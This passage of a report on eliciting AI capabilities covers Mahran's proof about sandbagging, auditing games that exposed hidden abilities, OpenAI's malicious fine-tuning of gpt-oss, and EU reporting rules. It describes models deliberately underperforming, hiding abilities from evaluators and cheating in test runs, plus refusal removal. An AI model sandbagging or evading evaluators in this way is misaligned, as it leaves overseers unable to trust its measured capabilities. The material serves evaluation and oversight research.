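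Experiments with locked models mainly test this last condition, and only partly. They can show that a method restores performance that researchers have already seen, but not that it would reach a higher level that nobody has seen. Redwood Research still thinks that success against several different kinds of hiding would be fairly strong evidence, because "stop underperforming" is a simple change that training on rewards for good answers should plausibly produce quickly.

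### What behaviour alone can't establish

In October 2026, Mahran published a proof that behavioural tests alone can't set an upper bound on a model's ability. The proof concerns which inputs the model and its evaluator can tell apart. In his worked example, each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. An evaluator that reads only the final answer can tell apart only ten kinds. A model that also reads the reasoning can reply exactly like one that doesn't, and the evaluator can't tell which it is testing. But a model that mistakes every 8 for a 3 has to treat the two alike, so it will fail on one of them if the evaluator tries both.

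Let P_A(s) be what the evaluator perceives of an input s, and P_B(s) what the model perceives. If the model can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, then what the evaluator perceives is a function of what the model perceives, P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)). Any behaviour E(P_A(s)) that depends only on what the evaluator perceives is therefore also available to the model, as E(h(P_B(s))). If the model can't distinguish some inputs that the evaluator can, no such h exists.

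A model that passes every test therefore draws at least the distinctions that the evaluator draws. A failed test shows that the model lacks a distinction only if the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can perceive the difference. Mahran concludes that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) needs the assumption that the model cooperates if the only evidence that an ability is missing is the model's behaviour.

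The theorem is idealised. It assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, not on earlier tests, and its guarantee that shortfalls will show up holds only if the evaluator tests every relevant input. Random replies weaken that guarantee, because a model that can't tell two inputs apart could pass on both by luck, with a probability of up to 1/4, or 1/4ᵐ if the evaluator tries each input m times. The theorem also covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but isn't sufficient.

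Most importantly, the proof shows only that a suitable imitation exists. A real model might not be able to work it out or carry it out without mistakes. A simple prompt exposed many of the locked models, so their imitation was far from exact. The proof rules out certainty that a low score reflects a model's true ability, but it doesn't establish how likely that is, which is what a developer usually has to judge.

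A test that treats failure as a sign of concealment will flag weak models that are hiding nothing and miss a model that hides its ability by appearing only as capable as the evaluator. In the auditing games, the blue team remained suspicious to the end of Yew, the padded copy of a small model, although it really was weak.

The theorem applies to a fixed model that an evaluator studies from outside, so it does not cover fine-tuning, which produces a different model. That is how fine-tuning on a single demonstration could expose Cedar after 160 person-hours of other methods had failed. The theorem also does not rule out Redwood Research's argument, which relies on assumptions about what training does as well as on test results.

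The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from sources that the model can't influence. A system log can contradict a model's account of what it did. A reading of its internal activity can show that it represents a distinction its answers don't reflect, although finding nothing proves little unless the reading captures everything relevant. In the auditing game, such readings suggested deception in Cedar on many tasks, but harmless quirks also triggered them in Baobab, which was benign, and the blue team didn't trust them. Le and colleagues found that a direction derived from school science questions identified sandbagging on hazardous knowledge almost perfectly. When they tried it on a different kind of hiding, it scored 0.42, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

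## OpenAI's gpt-oss study: matching effort to the actors of concern

Having the weights let researchers fine-tune the models that had hidden abilities. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and the developer can't withdraw it. The strongest credible setup for an open-weight model therefore includes training by people who want to misuse it.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could and tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but determined attackers would probably use a modified version.

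### The assumed attacker

The study covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from a dangerous level there and further fine-tuning seemed unlikely to help much. The study mainly tested whether gpt-oss could reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

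The assumed attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The attacker lacks the data and know-how more than the computing power. The original training took 2.1 million GPU-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), puts the cost of that computing at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, which is of the same order as the attacker's budget.

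Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. To help judge the absolute danger, they compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. They also compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see how capable the open-weight models that attackers could already download were.

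### What the training achieved

| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the baseline |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median expert) | Below the baseline |
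| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the baseline |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated network attacks | None measured | 0% without hints |

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and scored lower than o3 on the other three tests. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Its lead over all three open-weight models was statistically significant only on the unpublished protocols.

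Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so their comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. If the same training would have raised DeepSeek R1's score by 5 points, gpt-oss's lead on SecureBio's tests would disappear. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little, but it also means the open-weight models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

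The hacking results are harder to interpret. Training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four points. Many failures had little to do with hacking, such as when the model wasted time on slow commands, gave up too soon or guessed. Wallace and colleagues treat these failures as limits of the model's general ability as an agent, which earlier training was already meant to improve. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, some of these failures would count as spurious. The scaffold was also simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds that delegate work to subagents have done better in other studies.

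They also estimated what many more attempts would achieve:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons. Over 20 attempts, a 5% chance per attempt becomes 64% if the attempts are independent (α = 1), but only about 20% if α is 0.5. The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

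OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Why a refusal is not evidence of inability

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them, but after training, the model beat the expert baseline.

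If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share p of the rest correctly, its score is (1 − r) · p. A model that refuses 60% of questions and gets half of the others right scores 20%. A helpful-only version would score about 50% if the refused questions are no harder than the rest. A model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of its capability.

Removing refusals makes no difference on tests where the model already cooperates. Most of the biology tests use harmless laboratory problems as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and only the long-form questions led to many refusals. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused. o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version of o3 for hacking and a helpful-only version for biology.

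The extra training can also damage a model, so the helpful-only version's results may still understate the model's ability. Evaluators can check for this by testing the model on harmless questions before and after the training. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals to nearly 0% while maintaining the model's performance on difficult science questions.

For a closed model, the helpful-only score shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, and refusals offer some protection while they work. Refusals protect much less once the weights are public, because one person can remove the refusals and share the resulting model. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models before gpt-oss came out.

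### What outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. It says it didn't ask them to repeat the fine-tuning because the work took so many resources. The reviewers therefore didn't test whether another team could make the model more dangerous.

They submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added the test on unpublished protocols and reported refusals separately from other failures. It declined to have the model choose among several answers on every test, because it expected little gain.

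METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and considered its six most urgent ones at least partly addressed. Its main remaining concern was the definition of High. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so whether a model counted as High seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process to decide, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but it did not share them. An outsider can see that gpt-oss mostly performed below o3, but not how close either model was to High.

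OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and excluded actors with more resources than its assumed attacker. As an example of such an actor, METR describes a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up intended no harm, it would give novices a model they could not have made themselves. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the draft and final papers, though it says that its conclusions did not change.

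Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the study's biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would turn out to have been High capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the fine-tuning but said OpenAI had promised such tests for all its frontier models, had not kept the promise and had later quietly dropped it.

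Mowshowitz worried about the comparison with existing open-weight models. A developer can release a model slightly better than the rest, and that model then becomes the baseline for the next release. If each new model is 4 points better than the last, five releases add 20 points without any one of them seeming significant. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

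### Open-weight models since the study

The baseline has risen a lot since August 2025. By early 2026, the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, according to published estimates. With a gap of that size, the open-weight models of December 2026 would be about as good as the best closed models released between December 2025 and June 2026, which are much stronger than o3.

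AISI's tests showed that models from late 2025 could use very large token budgets effectively on hacking tasks. The gpt-oss study's low hacking scores and its finding that extra effort helped little are therefore poor guides to current open-weight models. A new model could be far more capable than gpt-oss and still add little beyond the capabilities of models people can already download.

### Whose effort should an evaluation match?

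AISI describes actors by their skills and resources, which don't always go together. For example, someone who can run a complicated scaffold may be unable to tell whether the model's advice is good. Time and access to the weights also matter. The table compares four kinds of actor, using rough, illustrative figures.

| Actor | Budget | Skill | Access to weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Up to hundreds of dollars | Ordinary prompts and ready-made tools, little subject knowledge | Published weights, including versions modified by others | Hours or days |
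| Funded criminal group | Up to millions of dollars | Strong in its own field, perhaps with a few AI engineers | Published weights, occasionally stolen ones | Weeks or months |
| State | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Specialists in AI and in weapons or hacking | Published weights and a serious chance of stealing others | Years |
| Developer's own staff | Whatever the company allots | Best knowledge of the model, but not always of the subject | Full access, including the training system | Usually weeks before a release |

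The developer's staff usually know the model best but have little time before a release. Outsiders can keep working on published weights for years, using techniques that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. No single evaluator can match everything a state might do, so a claim that a model is safe even in the hands of a state needs more support than an evaluator's failure to elicit dangerous capabilities.

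Sharing also makes the differences between actors less important, because once someone publishes a fine-tuned model or a good scaffold, casual users can benefit from it without the skill or money needed to build it. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should therefore match the effort of the most capable actor likely to share its work, even if the main worry is about novices.

In biology, OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, but the gpt-oss study assumed an expert attacker, and Wallace and colleagues note that preparing some of the training data took more expertise than a novice probably has. In cybersecurity, they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers. OpenAI's staff may be better at training models than any of these attackers, but a state's hackers would have better tools and experience of real attacks. The study's training data also included no previously unknown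 flaws in real software. Its failure to produce a model with dangerous hacking ability is therefore weaker evidence about what states could do with gpt-oss than its biology results are about what novices could do.

### What the developers' frameworks promise

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these frameworks on 65 criteria for the organisation SaferAI. One criterion is whether a company justifies why its elicitation methods are thorough enough to match the attackers it worries about.

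OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion for describing several elicitation strategies in a nuanced way. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%. Both recognise that tests should match what realistic attackers can do and list some methods, but neither gives quantitative details, such as how much money or labour would be enough. Five companies scored zero. OpenAI and Anthropic scored much lower on their frameworks as a whole, at 33% and 34% respectively.

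Google DeepMind scored 50%, the highest of the twelve companies, for tracking changes in risk that don't come from the model itself, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Ten of the companies scored 10% or less. In its first framework, from 2024, DeepMind aimed to repeat tests after every sixfold increase in effective training compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework also called for early-warning tests with a safety buffer to cover the time between rounds. A buffer that covered only the sixfold increase would leave no room for better elicitation, which can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to AISI's guide.

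Most frameworks contain little about improvements made to a model after it has passed its tests. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on this, with 50% each, while seven companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic accounts for widely available enhancements, and Microsoft promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written rather than their conduct, so OpenAI's 90% score doesn't conflict with METR's complaint about the company's unpublished threshold or with Adler's account of the dropped promise. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

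### Does enough effort make every model look dangerous?

If evaluators assumed unlimited effort, no model would ever pass, because an attacker with unlimited money and skill could always train it until it became dangerous. But such an attacker wouldn't need the published model in the first place. What matters for a release is how much the model adds to what a particular actor could already do:

added capability = best result with the model − best result without it

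Releasing a model makes almost no difference to an attacker who could build an equally good one, but it may make a large difference to a novice. Unlimited effort is therefore a poor assumption, because it hides the difference that the release makes and makes every model look dangerous.

The gpt-oss results also show that serious effort doesn't make every model look dangerous. OpenAI used its best training methods, but the model's hacking scores barely rose, and it still did worse than the median expert on published laboratory protocols.

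A claim about a named actor can be both demanding and testable. A developer could report, for example, that five experienced engineers, working with relevant experts for two months and using $2 million of computing, had failed to bring the model up to a published threshold. Readers could then judge whether a criminal group could do better, and another team could try to beat the result. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) similarly recommends that researchers limit their claims about safeguards to narrow, well-defined threats.

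The safety margin has to cover improvements in elicitation for as long as the claim needs to hold. Suppose the danger threshold is 60%, the best score so far is 45%, and better elicitation adds 5 points every six months. A developer that retests a closed model every six months needs a margin of at least 5 points, and this model has 15. If a later score comes too close to the threshold, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access. If the weights were published, the same model would reach the threshold after 18 months, and the developer could no longer do either. An open-weight model therefore needs a margin that covers all the years people might use it.

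## What reports must disclose: the EU Code of Practice and an audit of published studies

Readers can apply a safety margin to a score only if they know which model produced it and in what setup. Published studies seldom give enough of this information. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of scholarly work for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model and gave a numerical result. These came from medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, with a large group from other fields.

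### What the papers left out

A language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, extracted from each title and abstract which models the paper tested and which settings it reported, such as prompts, tools, scaffold and whether reasoning mode was on. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers with an accessible PDF. To check its output, Gringras and Salahshoor labelled a sample themselves and used 231 of those papers as a reference.

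| Disclosed in the full text | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Abstracts included even less detail, and only 2.2% of those about reasoning models mentioned whether reasoning was on. The share of papers with full disclosure rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in early 2026, but none of the 705 education papers achieved it.

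Many papers were also vague about which model they used. In 2025, the audit counted GPT-3.5 or an older model as the main model in 810 papers, but only 174 of them used the name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote just "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. Leading medical journals seem to do better on this point. Ko and colleagues checked 159 of their papers in 2025 and found that 96.9% gave the model version, though only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% covered web access.

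The tested models were also well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they compared the strongest model it tested with the strongest one on the market at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the strongest model in a typical paper was roughly ten months behind when it was tested, not counting any delay in publication.

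The size of this gap is much less certain than its direction. Most papers don't give the test date, so the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress. The audit also treated an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using the paper's date to interpret the name lowers the median gap to about 9 points.

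The index uses each model's best result across settings, so the gap reflects only the choice of model, and any loss from a weak setup is additional. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses compound by reducing a coding benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine downgrades, such as removing tools. Only three of the downgrades rest on direct measurements, and those three also involve a change of model, so the 9.9% is not a reliable estimate. The arithmetic is sound, though. Nine independent downgrades that each remove a tenth of the remaining performance would leave 0.9⁹, or 39%.

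About half the abstracts (52.5%) stated their conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. This does the most harm when the result is negative. "GPT-4o mini, without tools, failed at this diagnosis" remains true after a better model comes out, but "AI fails at diagnosis" may already have been false when published. However, Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

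The audit measures what papers report, so a paper that doesn't mention tools may still have used them. The audit also can't show how many results would change with a stronger model or setup. Its search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where Gringras and Salahshoor checked, and medicine is overrepresented among the papers with full text. The two human coders agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one. These limitations are unlikely to explain disclosure rates as low as 5.6%.

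### What the EU Code asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for the companies with the most capable models. They must evaluate and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The drafters of the rules on how to comply assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

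Those rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Act is binding and has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, a poorly elicited evaluation may therefore be evidence that a company has breached the Act.

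The Code's main rule on elicitation is in Appendix 3.2. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring companies to use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

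Two of these terms are stricter than they sound. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that notices a test and underperforms, so companies have to consider sandbagging. "State of the art" means going beyond best practice, which the Code defines as what developers generally accept, so a company can't defend a weak setup by pointing out that its competitors use the same one.

OpenAI followed the principle of matching misusers when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous, but the Code gives no figures for those misusers' resources. It does give figures for the theft of model weights, where companies must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A similar description for elicitation would let a regulator ask whether a company's own testers had at least as much time and money as the misusers it describes.

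The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. But the lighter checks that companies run between full assessments don't have to meet the elicitation standard, so a low score on one of them is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### What companies must report, and to whom

Before a model goes on the market, the company must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. In it, the company must explain how it elicited the model's capabilities, ran the tests and scored them. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the fully elicited model, and describe the testers' time, access and other resources. Finally, it must justify its safety margin and name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

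For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These give the regulator an impression of the test, but five runs are too few to reliably reveal occasional cheating. METR found cheating in about 4% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs. At that rate, five random runs would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of including at least one case, and it would take 74 runs to reach 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should for agents.

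A report can go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same. Under the Code, reasons to update a report include new tools, a larger computing budget and better evaluation methods. A company that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Companies must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

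Companies need to give the public only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the token budget or the number of attempts. A company could therefore give the regulator everything it needs to interpret a score without giving other readers enough to do the same.

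### Time and access for outside evaluators

The Code makes outside evaluation the default, and a company that skips it must explain why one of two exceptions applies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code's expectations with what evaluators get in practice. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators had about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's routine time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, even when staff don't have to build anything new.

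Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the first level, evaluators can query the model and a helpful-only version of it before release, read the model's written reasoning, and switch off its input and output filters. They also learn what the company found in its own tests, though perhaps only through yes-or-no assurances like those OpenAI gave METR. At the second level, they can also fine-tune the model on their own data, control how it samples its answers, and see details of the company's test methods. At the third, they can inspect and change the model's internal activity and read the company's full internal reports.

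The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it for each case. Charnock and colleagues think the first level of access corresponds to best practice, the second to the state of the art and the third to something more innovative. They consider the second level clearly feasible, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Their matching of levels to the Code's terms is an interpretation of an ambiguous text, based on public information about what companies provide.

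The first level seems too low for some of the work the Code expects. In AISI's auditing game, the testers caught the sandbagging model Cedar only once they could fine-tune it, which the first level doesn't allow. If a company's claim depends on the model having no hidden abilities, its evaluators need at least the second level.

Under the Code, after a model's release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not train on their tests without permission. If evaluators follow its disclosure procedure, the company may not retaliate against them or delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. METR had weaker protection when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish.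 For tests before release, the Code says companies should let evaluators control publication of their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

### Reporting standards compared

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, one of several standards for evaluation reports. It is a 13-item checklist for published studies. Journals would reject a paper that omitted any of three items: the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the best available AI or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about 500 characters. A companion document sets a different minimum, the version and the date of the test, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two minimums.

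Either minimum would help a clinician who wants to know which model a paper tested, but it isn't enough for readers who want to use the score as a lower bound, because it leaves out the tools, scaffold and budget. In ARC Prize's tests, changing only how the setup handled memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%, and a paper could meet the minimum while reporting either score.

Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson of MIT argue in a conference paper, also titled *Position*, that a score means little until the evaluator explains what capability it is supposed to measure. The four parts of their Evaluation Card cover what a higher score means, how the tasks are related, which conditions the evaluator varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another reasonable definition of capability.

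A simplified version of their model shows why the fixed conditions matter:

observed score = ability + shift from wording + shift from settings + shift from context + random error

Repeating a test averages out only random error. If a short token budget lowers the score by 15 points, a thousand repeats will give a precise score that is still 15 points too low. A reader who didn't know the budget could mistake the narrow error bars for good evidence about the model's limits.

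Jo and Wilson also tested seven small open models on eight tasks. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on one of them under a method that gives more credit for harder questions. Jo and Wilson concede that developers often need quick, simple benchmarks while building a model, but argue that even those rest on assumptions, which cause trouble when others reuse the scores to make bigger claims.

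Two further standards are narrower in scope. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), covers chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports. Charnock and colleagues cite STREAM as a template for describing tests more thoroughly without publishing dangerous details. AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. Neither was written for a test like METR's judgement tasks, where people score an agent's work on AI research.

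| What a reader needs to know | VERSIO-AI | Evaluation Card | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | No separate item | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | No separate item | No separate item | Yes |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes | As conditions held fixed or varied | As part of how the company elicited the model |
| Budget | Reasoning effort only | As a condition held fixed or varied | As part of how the company elicited the model |
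| What a higher score means | Partly | Yes | No separate item |
| Examples of runs | No separate item | No separate item | At least five per evaluation |

None of these three has a separate item for how many setups the evaluator tried or for how the score changes with different ways of counting cheating. An evaluator could fill in all three and still report the luckiest of ten setups. They work best as a starting point, with the missing items added.

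### Objections to disclosure

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports can help people who want to misuse a model. Transcripts may name particular pathogens or show how to get past a safeguard, and a description of a successful fine-tuning run gives readers some of what they need to repeat it. Evaluators have good reason to keep these details from the public. But readers can judge a lower bound without those details, as long as they know how many setups the evaluator tried, what budget each run had and how the scoring worked.

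Some of those numbers could still help an attacker. A capability curve, for example, shows whether more tokens are worth buying. But an attacker who already has the model could measure a rough curve for a few hundred dollars, since AISI's hacking runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. The Code's division between a full report for the regulator and a public summary makes sense for the few details that would save an attacker months.

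Trade secrets are a bigger concern for access than for publication. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out the model's size, and one who tests for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, accounts that expire, and confidentiality agreements for evaluators. These agreements have drawbacks too, as METR's experience with OpenAI shows, so they should protect specific secrets without restricting the evaluators' conclusions.

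Most of the facts that a published report needs to include reveal little about how a company built its model. If the company's best scaffold is secret, it can say so, describe in general terms what the scaffold does, and add the model's score with a public scaffold. Outsiders could then reproduce at least the public-scaffold score.

Reporting the setup takes very little work, because the evaluator had to choose it anyway and the logs contain most of the numbers. Running more setups, repeating tests and reading failures require money and staff time. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to leading models, since otherwise only well-funded laboratories will be able to test them properly. The Code lets smaller companies give less detail. A university group that can afford only an old model and one prompt can still report that setup and limit its conclusion to it.

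Companies also need staff to supervise outside evaluators, and a longer test may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single contact person to reduce the work. These measures won't remove the delay, but a developer can let evaluators start sooner by giving them an early version of the system, provided they can repeat the most important tests on the final version.

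### An invented report entry

The entry below is invented, including the model. It describes a test of whether a small criminal group with paid access could use an agent to break into servers.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Heron-2, version of 14 September 2026; helpful-only, with input and output filters off |
| Assumed actor | Five skilled hackers without access to the weights, paying up to $200 per attempt |
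| Tasks | Simulated servers, all private: 40 for development and 120 others for the test |
| Setups tried | Three scaffolds with two prompts each, three runs per development task; staff chose the setup with the highest development score (60%, against 43–57% for the rest) before starting the test |
| Tools | Command line, Python and common hacking programs; no internet |
| Token budget | 50 million per run, counting everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning and reread history |
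| Attempts and feedback | Five separate runs per task; up to 20 submissions per run, each followed by feedback on whether it was right |
| Scoring rule | Share of all runs that end in a break-in by permitted means |
| Cost and staff time | $12,960 for 720 development runs and $10,800 for 600 test runs; 30 person-days on elicitation and 12 on reading runs |
| Score | 53% (318 of 600 runs); 95% interval from 45% to 61%, calculated by resampling tasks |
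| Slope at the cap | 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens (the score was 51.5% at 25 million) |
| Cheating | Found in 24 runs; the score is 53% if they count as failures, 55% if discarded and 57% if they count as successes |
| Failures reviewed | 60 of the 258 honest failures: 45 real, 9 spurious and 6 tradeoffs; none credited as a success |
| Improvements known but not tried | Internet access, a larger budget, fine-tuning on hacking tasks, and a repair to the command-line tool that caused the 9 spurious failures |
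| Developer's assurances | The test tasks were not in the training data, and the company knows of no other technique that would add more than 5 points; nobody outside has checked either statement |
| Withheld from the public | Full prompts and transcripts, which the regulator and one outside evaluator have |

These details help a reader interpret the score. Each success cost $10,800/318, or about $34, far below the assumed limit of $200 per attempt, so the group could afford a larger budget. The slope is well above the plateau threshold of 1, so more tokens would probably help. If the faulty tool caused 9 in every 60 honest failures, it accounts for about 39 failed runs, and repairing it could add up to 6 points. The development score is 7 points above the test score, as expected after choosing the best of six setups.

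If the 120 tasks are a fair sample of their kind and staff caught nearly all the cheating, the entry supports the claim that, with these tools and up to 50 million tokens per run, Heron-2 succeeds in at least 45% of attempts at tasks like these.

It does not support the claim that a criminal group could not get Heron-2 to succeed in more than 61% of attempts. The 61% allows only for chance in the choice of tasks. A group that repaired the tool, connected the agent to the internet or paid for more tokens might do better.
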